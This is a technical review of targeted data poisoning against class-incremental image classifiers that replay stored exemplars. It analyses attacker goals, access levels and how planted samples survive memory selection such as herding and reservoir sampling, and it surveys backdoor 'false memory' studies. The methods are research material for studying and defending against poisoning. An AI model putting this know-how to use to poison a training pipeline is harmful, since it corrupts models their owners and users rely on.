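# Targeted poisoning of class-incremental learners that replay stored examples

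## Class-incremental learning and its memory of stored examples

Class-incremental learning trains a classifier in stages, called tasks, each of which brings labelled examples of new classes. After every task, the model has to choose among all the classes taught so far, with no indication of which task a test image belongs to. Neural networks trained this way tend to lose accuracy on old classes as they learn new ones. The usual remedy is to keep a small memory of examples from earlier tasks and mix them into later training.

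A sample that an attacker plants during one task can stay in that memory and return to the training data in every later task. The attacker may be able to use this to make the model misclassify one chosen class. Researchers have tested parts of such an attack on various learners and datasets, but how well the parts would work together is still largely inferred.

### The setting, and why networks forget

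In *iCaRL*, Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2016) set three conditions for calling an algorithm class-incremental. It must be able to train on a stream in which different classes appear at different times. At any point, it must provide a competitive classifier for the classes seen so far. Its computing and storage needs must also stay bounded, or at least grow very slowly. The last condition rules out the obvious solution of storing every example and retraining from scratch, so the memory has to be small.

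Class-incremental learning is a branch of continual learning, which means learning from a sequence of tasks. Another branch, task-incremental learning, is much easier because the model is given the task's identity at test time and only has to distinguish the classes within that task. Most of the earlier poisoning attacks on continual learners that Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) compare in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* used this easier setting, so their results may not carry over to class-incremental learning.

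A network forgets old classes because each training step uses the gradient of the error on the current examples to adjust the weights and reduce that error. When those examples all come from new classes, the error doesn't include mistakes on old ones, so a step can reduce it while making the network worse at recognizing old classes. Kluss and Bunzel (2026), in *Catastrophic Learning*, describe the new task's gradients as pointing against those of earlier tasks. The effect is most direct in the output layer, which gives every class a score. A new image belongs to none of the old classes, so training on it lowers their scores, and there are no old images to raise them again.

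The result is called catastrophic forgetting. Rebuffi and colleagues observed an extreme case when they trained a network on CIFAR-100, a standard image collection, ten classes at a time and without countermeasures. After the last batch, the network assigned every test image to one of the last ten classes. Freezing the network's features after the first batch produced the opposite bias, towards the classes learned first. Researchers call the ability to keep old knowledge stability and the ability to take in new knowledge plasticity. Every method described below trades one against the other.

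### A running example

CIFAR-100 contains small colour photographs in 100 classes, with 500 training images and 100 test images per class. A common benchmark divides it into ten tasks of ten classes and lets the learner keep 2,000 exemplars, which are labelled training examples that stay in memory after their task ends. This benchmark is the running example.

If the learner shares the memory equally among the classes so far, each class's allowance shrinks as follows:

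| Tasks completed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplars per class | 200 | 100 | 66–67 | 50 | 40 | 33–34 | 28–29 | 25 | 22–23 | 20 |

A class from the first task starts with 40% of its training images in memory and ends with 4%. During the tenth task, each new class has 500 training images available, while each old class has 22 or 23.

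### One training stage, step by step

Replay is the practice of mixing exemplars into the training data of later tasks. The fourth task of the running example shows how it works in iCaRL, the learner that Rebuffi and colleagues introduced:

1. **New data arrive.** The learner receives 5,000 labelled images of ten new classes and adds ten outputs to the network. The memory holds 66 or 67 exemplars for each of the 30 old classes.
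2. **The learner mixes in the exemplars.** It joins all 2,000 to the new images, which gives a training set of 7,000.
3. **The learner updates the model.** Training passes over this combined set many times (70 in the CIFAR-100 experiments of Rebuffi and colleagues).
4. **The learner refills the memory.** The allowance falls to 50 per class. The learner discards 16 or 17 exemplars of each old class and selects 50 of the 500 images of each new class. It makes the selection by herding, which keeps the average of the chosen exemplars close to the class average. The other 450 images are not available to later tasks.

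The last step matters most to an attacker. A planted image that is not selected can still influence the weights during its own task, but the learner will not train on it in later tasks.

Some other learners draw a few exemplars at random for each small batch of new images, and some update the memory after every batch instead of at the end of the task.

### Four learners

**Experience Replay** is the simplest version. In the form tested in *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning* (Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2019), the learner takes ten new examples and ten random exemplars at each step, applies the same loss (the error measure that training reduces) to all twenty, makes one update and then revises the memory. It passes over each task's data only once. On a version of CIFAR-100 split into tasks, a single exemplar per class raised accuracy by 15% over methods without a memory,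 and 13 exemplars per class raised it by about 28%. However, Chaudhry and colleagues gave the network the task's identity, so these gains are not class-incremental results.

**iCaRL** adds two things to replay. One is a different rule for assigning labels, which the next part of this section explains. The other is distillation, a technique for holding a network close to its own earlier outputs. Before training on a new task, iCaRL runs the current network on every image in the combined set and records a score $q_y$ between 0 and 1 for each old class $y$. During training, each old class contributes the following term to the loss, where $g_y(x)$ is the updated network's score for image $x$:

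$$-\left[q_y \log g_y(x) + (1-q_y)\log(1-g_y(x))\right]$$

For a new class, the term has the same form, with $q_y$ replaced by 1 if the image has that class's label and by 0 otherwise.

Under this loss, the recorded scores set the training targets for the old classes, whatever an exemplar's stored label is. A wrong label therefore affects training directly only during the task in which it arrives. In later tasks it affects training through the recorded scores, because the network that produced them was trained on the wrong label. The stored label still determines which class average the exemplar counts towards. These points follow from the published algorithm, but Rebuffi and colleagues ran no experiments with poisoned data.

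**ER-ACE** is Experience Replay with an asymmetric loss. In *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning*, Caccia, Aljundi and colleagues (2021) studied what happens to a network's feature vectors, the lists of numbers it computes from an image before assigning a label, when a new class first appears. The feature vectors of the new class tend to fall near or between the clusters of old classes. Under plain replay, the first few updates then push the old clusters out of place, and a small memory makes this hard to repair.

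ER-ACE computes the loss for incoming images over only the classes in the incoming batch, and the loss for replayed exemplars over all classes. New images therefore help to separate new classes from old only after they have been stored in memory and replayed. Caccia and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, split into twenty tasks of five classes, with one pass over the data. Final accuracy was 25.8% for ER-ACE, 19.8% for plain Experience Replay and 17.3% for iCaRL. These figures are low partly because of the single pass, since a network trained once on all 100 classes shuffled together also reached only 19.8%.

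ER-ACE learns the boundary between old and new classes from replayed data alone, so a planted exemplar could plausibly do more harm there than in plain replay. Caccia and colleagues did not test this.

**DER (expandable)**, short for Dynamically Expandable Representation, enlarges the part of the network that computes features with every task. Yan, Xie and He introduced it in *DER* (2021). The learner freezes the existing feature extractors, adds a new one and trains it on the new images together with the exemplars. A single output layer takes the joined outputs of all the extractors. The learner then resets that layer and retrains it on a subset with equal numbers of images from every class, to offset the surplus of new images. Dark Experience Replay is an unrelated method with the same initials that stores a model's past outputs alongside its exemplars. Its extended version is called DER++.

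Freezing the older extractors limits what later poison can do to them, but it also preserves whatever an extractor learned from poison in its own task. The output layer still trains on the exemplars for each new task. The method also makes the model large, and *Continual Learning in the Presence of Repetition* (2024) points out that every branch has to run for each prediction. In the ten-task benchmark, the model averaged 61.6 million parameters, against 11.2 million for a single network, although pruning reduced this to about 5 million with little loss of accuracy.

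### What accuracy to expect without an attacker

*Uniform Herding* (Subedi, 2026) gives recent figures for the running example, using ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network. Forgetting here means the average drop, in percentage points, from a task's best accuracy to its final accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy after ten tasks | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | about 8% | about 80 points |
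| iCaRL | 42.33% | 24.87 points |
| Uniform Herding | 44.00% | 17.22 points |

Uniform Herding reselects the exemplars of every class after each task. To do so, it keeps a pool of candidates up to three times the size of the active memory, so it was not compared with iCaRL at equal storage. Subedi used one division of the classes into tasks and three random seeds. The method's accuracy fell to 33.95% with a memory of 500 exemplars and rose to 47.32% with 4,000.

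Higher accuracy than this is possible with a memory of 2,000 examples. Yan and colleagues reported 65.34% after the tenth task for expandable DER without pruning, also with ResNet-18. Papers also report different accuracy measures. The 64.1% that Rebuffi and colleagues give for iCaRL is not comparable with Subedi's 42.33%, because it is an average over all ten stages, including the early ones with few classes to confuse.

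Accuracy on old classes declines considerably even without an attack. A low score on one class is therefore weak evidence that an attack worked until researchers compare it with a clean run, which uses the same training sequence, settings and random seed but no poison.

### Two ways of assigning a label

Experience Replay, ER-ACE and expandable DER use an ordinary output layer. In its basic form, the layer has a weight vector $w_y$ for each class $y$. For an image with feature vector $\varphi(x)$, it predicts the class with the largest product $w_y^\top \varphi(x)$. Training sets the weights, and prediction does not use the memory.

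iCaRL discards the output layer at prediction time. It computes the average feature vector of each class's exemplars,

$$\mu_y = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{p \in P_y} \varphi(p),$$

where $P_y$ is the set of $m$ exemplars stored for class $y$, and assigns the image to the class with the nearest average. Rebuffi and colleagues chose this rule because output weights can fall out of step with the features. When training on a new task changes $\varphi$, the old weight vectors no longer fit, whereas the learner can simply recompute the averages from the stored images.

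The choice of rule has a large effect. Subedi kept the training procedure the same and replaced the nearest-average rule with the output layer. Accuracy fell from 44.00% to 33.54%, and forgetting rose from 17.22 to 47.58 points.

Poison reaches the two kinds of classifier by different routes. With an output layer, a planted exemplar can only act through training, by shifting the weights and features a little each time the learner replays it. With a nearest-average classifier it can act in that way too, but it also enters the average directly. If a planted image $z$ takes the place of a genuine exemplar $p$, the average moves by

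$$\frac{\varphi(z)-\varphi(p)}{m}.$$

iCaRL scales feature vectors to length 1, so two of them can be at most 2 apart, and the average can move by at most $2/m$ before rescaling. In the running example that limit is 0.01 after the first task and 0.1 after the tenth. A single planted exemplar that survives every cut could thus count for ten times as much at the end as at the start. An attacker could use the shift to move the chosen class's average away from its own test images, or to bring another class's average closer to them. This is geometry and not an experimental result, and whether such a shift changes any predictions depends on how far apart the class averages lie.

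### Data poisoning and its usual kinds

Data poisoning is the deliberate manipulation of training data in order to change a model's predictions. Pawlak and colleagues follow the usual division into three kinds:

- **Indiscriminate poisoning** aims to lower the model's performance overall.
- **Targeted poisoning** aims to change the predictions for certain inputs while performance on everything else stays normal.
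- **Backdoor poisoning** is a form of targeted poisoning that hides a pattern, the trigger, in training samples. The model behaves normally until the attacker adds the same trigger to a test input.

An attack that makes a model misclassify one class from an earlier task is a form of targeted poisoning whose target is a whole class rather than a few selected inputs. It needs no trigger, because the attacker wants the model to misclassify ordinary test images of that class.

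The most closely related studies had different goals. Pawlak and colleagues corrupted the images of a single task and measured the damage to earlier and later tasks, but their learners stored no examples. Kluss and Bunzel attacked three learners that do store examples, iCaRL, expandable DER and ER-ACE, using handwritten digits and the ten-class CIFAR-10. They mainly tried to stop the model from learning a current or future task, but also examined whether the attacks increased forgetting.

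Pawlak and colleagues also point out a weakness of training in stages. Most standard defences assume that only a small fraction of the training data is poisoned, but a single task has much less data than the whole training set, and one supplier might provide all of it. In the running example, that supplier would provide 5,000 images, any of which could be stored in the memory.

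## What the attacker wants, knows and can change

An attack on one class must make the model misclassify ordinary images of that class after some later task, while keeping accuracy on the other classes about what it would have been without poison. Preserving that accuracy keeps the attack hidden, because an owner who sees accuracy fall everywhere has good reason to discard the model.

### The goal, stated formally

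Let $c$ be the target class, meaning the class whose test images the attacker wants the model to get wrong. The learner meets $c$ in task $k$, the attacker plants poison in task $k$ or later, and the damage counts after a later task $T$. For any class $j$, let $A_j^{0}(T)$ be the share of its test images that the model labels correctly after task $T$ in the clean run, and let $A_j^{P}(T)$ be the same share in the poisoned run. The effect of the poison on class $j$ is

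$$\Delta_j(T) = A_j^{0}(T) - A_j^{P}(T).$$

The attacker wants $\Delta_c(T)$ to be large while $|\Delta_j(T)| \le \varepsilon$ for every other class $j$ seen so far, where $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance.

Suppose, with invented figures, that after the tenth task of the running example, the learner correctly classifies 40 of the 100 test images of a first-task class in the clean run, and 5 in the poisoned run. The attack has lowered that class's accuracy by 35 points. The other 60 errors are ordinary forgetting and do not count towards the attack's effect. Accuracy over all 100 classes falls by only 0.35 points, which an owner could easily put down to chance.

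The goal comes in two versions. In the weaker one, any wrong label will do. In the stronger one, the attacker wants the images of $c$ to receive one particular wrong label, the destination label $d$. If $R_{c\to d}(T)$ is the share of class $c$'s test images that the model labels $d$, the attacker then wants

$$R_{c\to d}^{P}(T) - R_{c\to d}^{0}(T)$$

to be large. The stronger version matters where one mistake is far more useful to the attacker than the rest, such as a detector that passes hostile network traffic as harmless. It can succeed without lowering the accuracy of $d$ itself. The model may still recognize every image of $d$ while also applying that label to images of $c$.

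An attacker may also want $\Delta_c(k)$ to stay close to zero, so that the target class passes any check made right after its own task and the damage appears only later.

Poisoning attacks were aimed at single classes before they were used that way in continual learning. In *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*, Zhao and Lao (2020) made models misclassify a "victim" class while keeping their accuracy on the others. In a separate attack, they made models assign new images to a chosen "supplanter" class. They tested both attacks on datasets up to the size of ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, but the models learned all the classes together, so the results don't show whether the effect would last through several further tasks.

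### Goals that are easy to confuse with it

An attacker's least selective goal is to lower overall accuracy. Perla, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Are Exemplar-Based Class Incremental Learning Models Victim of Black-Box Poison Attacks?*, aimed poison at the stored exemplars of six learners. The results in their supplement are averages over tasks and final accuracies over all classes, which cannot show whether one class lost more accuracy than the rest.

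An attacker may instead want to erase a whole past task. *PACOL* (Liu and Ditzler, 2023) describes an attack of the same name, designed to make a learner forget an earlier task while the other tasks seem unaffected. The smaller the task, the closer this goal is to erasing a single class. Many experiments use tasks of only two classes, whereas each task in the running example has ten.

The attacker may instead want to prevent the model from learning a class at all. Kluss and Bunzel call such poison a learning blocker. The formal statement above excludes this goal because it requires the learner to have first learned $c$ in task $k$.

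Planting a backdoor is the goal with the longest history in continual learning. Like the one-class goal, it is selective, but it depends on a trigger, so the attacker has to alter test images as well as training data.

### Backdoors and "false memory"

Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020) presented the first of these attacks in *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners*. They took the term "false memory" from psychology, where it means a recollection distorted by misleading information. They attacked elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks and stores no examples. The penalty also helps preserve a trigger once the network has learned it.

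The experiment used five tasks made from handwritten digits, each with its own fixed scrambling of the pixels. The attacker put a small grey square in the corner of 1% of the training images in later tasks and labelled those images as class 0. The attacker then added the square to some test images from the first task, whose training data contained no poison.

When half of the first task's test images carried the square, accuracy on that task fell from about 98% to 68.6% with poison in all four later tasks, and to 90.4% with poison in only the last two. If accuracy on the images without the square stayed at about 98%, the model misclassified about 61% of the images with the square in the first case and 17% in the second. Both rates are well below the "complete control" that Umer and colleagues claim is possible with poison in a single task.

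In the same experiment, when no test image carried the square, the poisoned model scored 97.97% on the first task and the clean model scored 97.79%. "Forgetting" is therefore a misleading word for the result, because the poisoned model could still do the task and had also learned a rule about grey squares.

Umer and Polikar (2021), in *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models*, replaced the square with a frame of pixels too faint for a person to see. They also extended the attack to generative replay, in which a second network generates imitations of old training images and the learner trains on these instead of stored images. Because the learner keeps seeing clean imitations of the target task, which counteract the trigger, the attacker took images from the target task itself, added the frame and a false label, and inserted them into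 the training data of the other tasks.

Unlike the 2020 study, this one included class-incremental tests. With poison in 1% of the training data of every task except the first, accuracy on triggered first-task images fell steeply:

| Dataset and learner | Clean run | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits, generative replay | 72.9% | 8.9% |
| Rotated digits, generative replay with distillation | 80.2% | 8.8% |
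| Digits in pairs, generative replay | 84.1% | 42.0% |
| Digits in pairs, generative replay with distillation | 95.0% | 43.0% |

In the tests on pairs, the first task had two classes and only one carried the trigger, so even a fully successful attack would leave accuracy on that task near 50%. Accuracy on the other tasks stayed within about three points of the clean run.

In *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger* (2022), Umer and Polikar poisoned only the last of the five tasks. The class-incremental results hardly changed, at 8% and 10% on rotated digits and 43% and 44% on pairs. The attack also worked on CIFAR-10 in an easier setting, with the same two labels in every task, where 99% to 100% of the triggered images received the attacker's label. Umer and Polikar did not try a class-incremental version of CIFAR-10 because generative replay already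 fails there without an attack, so the class-incremental evidence for false memory comes only from handwritten digits.

We can learn less about planted exemplars from these studies than their success rates suggest, because none of the learners stored real images and so no poisoned sample could be replayed from memory. In the 2021 algorithm, the generator also trains on the triggered images and might reproduce them later, but Umer and Polikar did not report whether it did. In the 2022 study, no task followed the poisoned one, so no later training could weaken the poison's effect.

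### What the attacker may know

Knowledge determines how precisely an attacker can design the poison. Six kinds matter here:

- The current task's data. Anyone who supplies images for a task has at least their own share of it. Pawlak and colleagues assume no more than this, and their supplier does not even know when the learner will use the images.
- Earlier data, above all images of the target class. Both PACOL and the trigger attack on generative replay use images from the target task. When a class is an everyday object, an attacker could probably collect substitutes.
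- Future classes. A model's purpose may reveal what it will learn next, and its owner may have collected the data already. Kluss and Bunzel's attacks need the data of one task and at least one label from another.
- The model's weights. With these an attacker can compute how a change to an image would alter training. Without them, the attacker can train a surrogate model as a stand-in, or try to copy the victim by querying it, which Kluss and Bunzel suggest as a way round this requirement.
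- The learning method. Umer and Polikar changed their attack once they assumed that the attacker knew the victim used generative replay. For a learner with stored exemplars, the way it assigns labels matters too.
- The memory rule, which decides which samples the learner keeps and which it later discards. An attacker who does not know it may spend effort on images that never leave their first task.

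The last item matters much more for an attack through stored exemplars than for the trigger attacks, whose victims had no such memory.

### Three levels of access

How much an attacker knows about the model doesn't determine how much of the training data they can change. For example, a supplier may control thousands of training images without knowing anything about the model, while a researcher who has the published weights may be unable to change any of the data.

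**Contributing training data** is the lowest level. A company that sells labelled images controls the images and their labels, while a labelling contractor controls only the labels. Someone who posts pictures on a website that the owner collects from controls the images and perhaps nothing else. This last position can be cheap to obtain. Liu and Ditzler cite a finding by Carlini and colleagues that poisoning a web-scale dataset could cost less than 60 dollars. Contributors at this level cannot put samples into the memory themselves, so they depend on the learner to select them.

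Class-incremental learning also limits the labels an attacker can use, because each task normally accepts labels only for its new classes. In the running example, a supplier to the fourth task could submit pictures of a first-task class, but only under one of the ten new labels. A destination label chosen at this level would therefore have to come from a task that the attacker supplies. A supplier to the target class's own task has more options, including submitting unsuitable images under the target class's name. These points follow from the training procedure, and the restriction would loosen if the owner let old classes reappear in later tasks.

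**Writing to the memory** means changing exemplars after the learner has stored them. In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (Ariffin, Haris and colleagues, 2026), the attacker gets this access by breaking into the exemplar store or the labelling pipeline that feeds it. Kluss and Bunzel describe similar attackers, such as a malicious employee or an intruder on the database server. Such an attacker can bypass the selection rule. After the fourth task of the running example, replacing every exemplar of one class would change 50 images, or 2.5% of the memory.

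A change to the stored examples could take effect immediately or after a delay. In iCaRL, a changed exemplar would affect predictions the next time the class averages were recomputed, without any further training. The same change would have no effect on a learner with an ordinary output layer until training on the next task began.

**Choosing which exemplars are replayed** requires control over part of the training process, such as the code that samples from the memory. A dishonest provider of outsourced training would have this control but could also alter the model directly, so this level of access is more interesting when the attacker controls only the sampling component. Such an attacker adds no false content and can simply leave the target class out of rehearsal. The learner would then probably forget that class as it would any unrehearsed class, which would suit an attacker who accepts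 any wrong label better than one who wants a particular one. The opportunity is greatest in learners that draw a few exemplars for each small batch. iCaRL trains on the whole memory, so leaving out a class would clearly depart from the method.

### How the studies compare

Pawlak and colleagues compare seven attacks on continual learners, including their own, by setting and by access to the data stream and the model. Some of their entries need qualifying. They list the 2020 attack by Umer and colleagues as needing access to several tasks, but that study also tested poison in a single task. They list Liu and Ditzler's PACOL as both task-incremental and domain-incremental, which means that every task has the same classes but different-looking inputs. Liu and Ditzler do use the term "task-incremental", but they describe a model that predicts classes without being told which task an input belongs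 to, which is closer to class-incremental learning.

The comparison omits the two later papers by Umer and Polikar, although both include class-incremental tests. This affects Pawlak and colleagues' claim that theirs is the first class-incremental attack to poison one task without access to the model. Umer and Polikar had done this in 2022, though their attack used images from an earlier task and a trigger at test time. The claim holds only if "access to a single task" also limits what the attacker can see, so the table below lists knowledge and access separately.

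| Study | Goal | Attacker knows | Attacker can change | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and Lao | Misclassify one class | Enough to craft images from gradients | Training images | Ordinary training, no tasks |
| Umer and colleagues | Backdoor against a past task | Data of the poisoned tasks | 1% of data in one or more later tasks; test images | Task-incremental; no exemplars |
| Umer and Polikar, 2021 | Backdoor against a past task | Type of learner; for generative replay, also target-task images | 1% of data in every other task; test images | Domain- and class-incremental; no exemplars |
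| Umer and Polikar, 2022 | Backdoor against a past task | As in 2021 | 1% of data in the last task; test images | Domain- and class-incremental; no exemplars |
| Liu and Ditzler | Erase a past task | Model gradients; target-task images | A small share of images in later tasks | Domain- and task-incremental; no exemplars |
| Pawlak and colleagues | Lower accuracy on earlier and later tasks | Data of one task | Images of that task | Class-incremental; no exemplars |
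| Kluss and Bunzel | Block a current or future task | Data of one task and a label from another; for four of six attacks, also the model | Images or labels of one task | Class-incremental; stores exemplars |
| Perla and colleagues | Lower accuracy generally | Predicted labels; images unrelated to the victim's data | Images aimed at the memory | Class-incremental; stores exemplars |
| Ariffin and colleagues, label flipping | Lower accuracy generally | Stored exemplars | Labels in the memory | Class-incremental; stores exemplars |
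| Ariffin and colleagues, backdoor | Pass one class as harmless when triggered | Stored exemplars | Exemplars in the memory; test inputs | Class-incremental; stores exemplars |

Pawlak and colleagues compare four more attacks, which they class as task-incremental. By their account, a 2022 attack by Li and Ditzler and a 2023 attack by Han and colleagues need the model and several tasks. BrainWash, a 2024 attack by Abbasi and colleagues, needs the model but only one task. A 2023 attack by Kang and colleagues needs one task and no model.

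No study in the table targets a single class with poisoned exemplars and then measures the effect on ordinary test images after later tasks. The backdoor experiment by Ariffin and colleagues comes closest. They trained a detector on network traffic records, with eight classes split into four tasks, and let the attacker write to the memory but not the model. After each task, the attacker picked one class at random from those seen so far and planted exemplars with an unusual timing pattern and the label "benign". Overall accuracy stayed between 97.8% and 99.9%, against 99.95% without poison, while nearly all traffic of the chosen class that carried the timing pattern passed as benign.

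Ariffin and colleagues report nine success rates. Six lie between 95% and 100%, but the other three run from 150% to 220%, which is impossible for a share of test samples. They attribute the impossible values to very small numbers of triggered samples and to test data that still held triggers from an earlier round. They also used a single random seed, which is another reason to treat the rates with caution.

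Even without these problems, the experiment would leave much of the one-class attack untested. The detector failed only on traffic with the trigger. The attacker poisoned the memory again each time the learner rebuilt it, so no planted exemplar had to survive selection. The target also changed from task to task, so the results do not follow the decline of one class.

The label-flipping experiment in the same study is weak evidence about selective attacks, because the attacker gave every stored exemplar a wrong label. Accuracy fell to 0.5% at what the abstract calls a 1% budget, but the 1% is the share of each class's training data held in memory. The same detector also scored 0.5% when trained without replay, so the poisoned memory gave about the same accuracy as no memory.

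Kluss and Bunzel study a similar setting. Their tasks usually introduce a single label each, so a learning blocker can in effect target one class, and their learners store exemplars. But the targeted class is one the model is learning or has yet to learn. An attack on an old class has to overcome the genuine exemplars the learner already stores for that class, or get enough poison into the memory to outweigh them.

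## How a planted sample enters the memory and stays there

A planted sample is replayed in later tasks only if it passes the learner's selection rule and stays in memory each time the learner removes stored samples as new classes arrive. The odds depend heavily on the rule.

### Three selection rules

**Random choice per class** gives every class an equal quota. The learner fills each quota with randomly chosen training images from that class, and discards exemplars at random when the quota shrinks.

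**Reservoir sampling** treats the training data as one long stream and has no quotas. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds of Replay-based Continual Learning* (2025) describes it as a common choice for replay. For a memory of size $M$, the procedure that Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019) set out in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* runs as follows:

1. Store the first $M$ items.
2. When item number $i$ arrives, with $i > M$, store it with probability $M/i$.
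3. To make room for it, discard one stored item chosen at random.

After $n$ items, each of them has the same chance, $M/n$, of being in the memory. The newest item has this chance by step 2. An older item was in the memory with probability $M/(n-1)$ and loses its place with probability $\frac{M}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{M} = \frac{1}{n}$, so its chance is now

$$\frac{M}{n-1}\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \frac{M}{n}.$$

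**Herding**, the rule in iCaRL, involves no chance once the network's features are fixed. Let $X$ be the training images of a class and $\mu$ the average of their feature vectors. Rebuffi and colleagues choose the $k$-th exemplar as

$$p_k = \underset{x \in X}{\operatorname{argmin}} \left\| \mu - \frac{1}{k}\left[\varphi(x) + \sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\varphi(p_j)\right] \right\|.$$

At each step, the learner adds the image that brings the average of the chosen exemplars closest to the class average. The published formula doesn't exclude images already chosen, but Subedi's version does. This produces a list in order of priority, so when the quota falls to $m$, iCaRL keeps the first $m$ exemplars and drops the rest without re-evaluating the images.

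### Whose place a planted image takes

Under the two rules with quotas, an exemplar counts toward the quota for its label, whatever the picture shows. For example, one of Kluss and Bunzel's attacks introduces handwritten 2s labeled as 9s before the model has been trained on any real 9s. A learner with class quotas would store them as exemplars of 9.

This gives an attacker who targets one class two routes. Poison that carries the target class's own label displaces genuine exemplars of that class, one for one. Images of the target class that arrive in a later task under a new label take slots from the new class instead, so the target class keeps its genuine exemplars. Under reservoir sampling, the label does not affect which exemplars are displaced, because each newly stored sample replaces a random exemplar of any class.

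### The odds under random selection

Suppose that the attacker poisons 25 of the 500 images of a first-task class in the running example, and that the learner selects and discards at random. With $m$ exemplars left, the expected number of poisoned ones is $0.05m$, and the chance that none is left is

$$\binom{475}{m} \Big/ \binom{500}{m}.$$

| Tasks completed | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
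| Exemplars of the class | 200 | 100 | 50 | 25 | 20 |
| Expected poisoned exemplars | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Chance that none is left | almost 0 | 0.3% | 7% | 27% | 35% |

The expected share of poison stays at 5% throughout, but the actual share depends increasingly on chance. After the tenth task, there is a 35% chance that the class has no poison in memory and a 26% chance that it has at least two poisoned exemplars, or at least 10% of its quota. For a 95% chance of at least one poisoned image remaining in memory, an attacker would have to poison about 69 of the 500 images, or 14%.

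Reservoir sampling gives almost the same figures, but the number of exemplars per class also varies by chance. The memory holds 40% of the stream after the first task and 4% after the tenth, so the expected numbers of planted samples in memory are again 10 and 1, and the chance that none remain after the tenth task is 36%.

Poisoned images that arrive later have fewer chances to be replayed but end up equally common in the memory. A class from the fourth task starts with 50 exemplars, so if 25 of its 500 images are poisoned, an expected 2.5 of them enter the memory at first. After the tenth task, the expected number is 1, the same as for a first-task class.

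### The odds under herding

With herding, an exemplar's place in the list determines how long it stays in memory. A first-task exemplar among the first 20 stays through the tenth task, while one in place 30 is dropped after the seventh, when the quota falls below 30.

In an extreme case, ten poisoned images take the first ten places. They make up 5% of the class's 200 exemplars after the first task. Since later cuts remove only genuine images, their share rises to 20% after the fourth task and to half of the remaining 20 exemplars after the tenth. They never exceed 0.5% of the whole memory. If the ten images were in places 21 to 30, they would also start at 5%, but would begin to drop out after the seventh task and be gone after the tenth.

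An attacker therefore gains more from a few high places than from many low ones. Rebuffi and colleagues made the order permanent because the learner no longer has the full class average when it has to shrink a quota. They built the list so that the first images, however many are kept, approximate that average well. The same design would protect a planted image near the top.

### Does herding keep only the harmless ones?

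Herding ranks first the image whose features are closest to the class average. A planted image with this rank seems likely to do little harm. If it replaces another image near the average, the class average that iCaRL uses for prediction hardly moves, and training on it teaches the network much the same as training on a typical genuine image. Poison that lies far from the class could do more harm but seems less likely to rank high. This argument suggests that herding keeps the least harmful planted images in memory longest.

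The argument is plausible but has several gaps. One is that only the first choice has to be close to the average. Later choices correct the errors of earlier ones, which can favour an outlier. Suppose five images have the single-number features 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, which average 4, and herding may take each image only once. It takes 4, then 3, then 2, which average 3. Adding 10 would bring the average to 4.75, while adding 1 would bring it down to 2.5, so herding takes 10 next, even though 10 is twice as far as 1 from the overall average.

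The average also includes the poisoned images, so 25 of them among 500 contribute 5% of it. An attacker who supplies every image of a class controls the whole average, and herding then keeps the images that best represent their data.

Timing also matters because iCaRL selects exemplars after training on the task, when the network may have already learned to treat mislabelled images as members of the class. *May the Forgetting Be with You* (Millunzi, Bonicelli and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect on the loss. It trained ER-ACE on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong and tracked the first task's exemplars during the second task. Under ordinary replay, the losses of correctly and wrongly labelled exemplars became indistinguishable. This suggests that a wrong label alone may not keep an image looking unusual for long, although the experiment measured loss rather than distance from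 a class average.

Finally, the features keep changing after selection. An image that was typical when iCaRL ranked it may lie far from its class several tasks later, yet it keeps its original rank. To exploit this, an attacker would have to predict how the features will change, which seems hard without a good surrogate model.

A direct test would record the rank that herding gives each poisoned image and the harm the image does later. The closest evidence comes from studies of accidental label errors, which used selection rules other than herding. Bang, Koh and colleagues (2022), in *Online Continual Learning on a Contaminated Data Stream with Blurry Task Boundaries*, argue that a rule that seeks varied exemplars may store many mislabelled ones, because these look unusual. Choosing examples with a small loss gives a cleaner but less varied memory. In *Continual Learning on Noisy Data Streams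 via Self-Purified Replay* (2021), a memory built to exclude wrong labels filtered out 96% of them when 20% of all labels were wrong. Both findings fit the idea that a preference for typical examples keeps crude poison out.

Bang and colleagues score each exemplar by combining its loss with its similarity to other exemplars of the same label, and discard the one with the highest score. This rule tends to keep images that have a low loss and differ from others with the same label. A carefully poisoned image, altered so subtly that its label still looks right, might have both properties.

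Millunzi and colleagues' selection rule is harder to get past at first but more lenient later. It admits only the quarter of each batch with the lowest loss, and it preferentially discards high-loss exemplars from the current task. Once a task is over, the rule protects its high-loss exemplars because they may be difficult but correctly labelled. Millunzi and colleagues accept that a few mislabelled examples may also remain. The main hurdle for a planted exemplar would then be surviving the first task, after which a high loss would help it stay in memory.

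An owner who distrusts herding could choose stored examples at random instead, and might lose only a little performance. When Subedi made this change within Uniform Herding, final accuracy fell by 2.39 points and forgetting rose by 1.16 points, though three random seeds are too few to estimate the rise in forgetting reliably.

### Selecting afresh after every task

iCaRL ranks the images in each class once, but Uniform Herding selects again after every task, using the network's current features and a pool of up to three candidates for each place in memory. A planted image in the pool can therefore gain or lose a place after each task.

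An early high rank is no longer permanent. If training moves a poisoned image away from the rest of its class, the next selection may drop it, whereas iCaRL would have kept it. This makes it harder for ten images to hold their places until they fill half the quota, as in the extreme case above.

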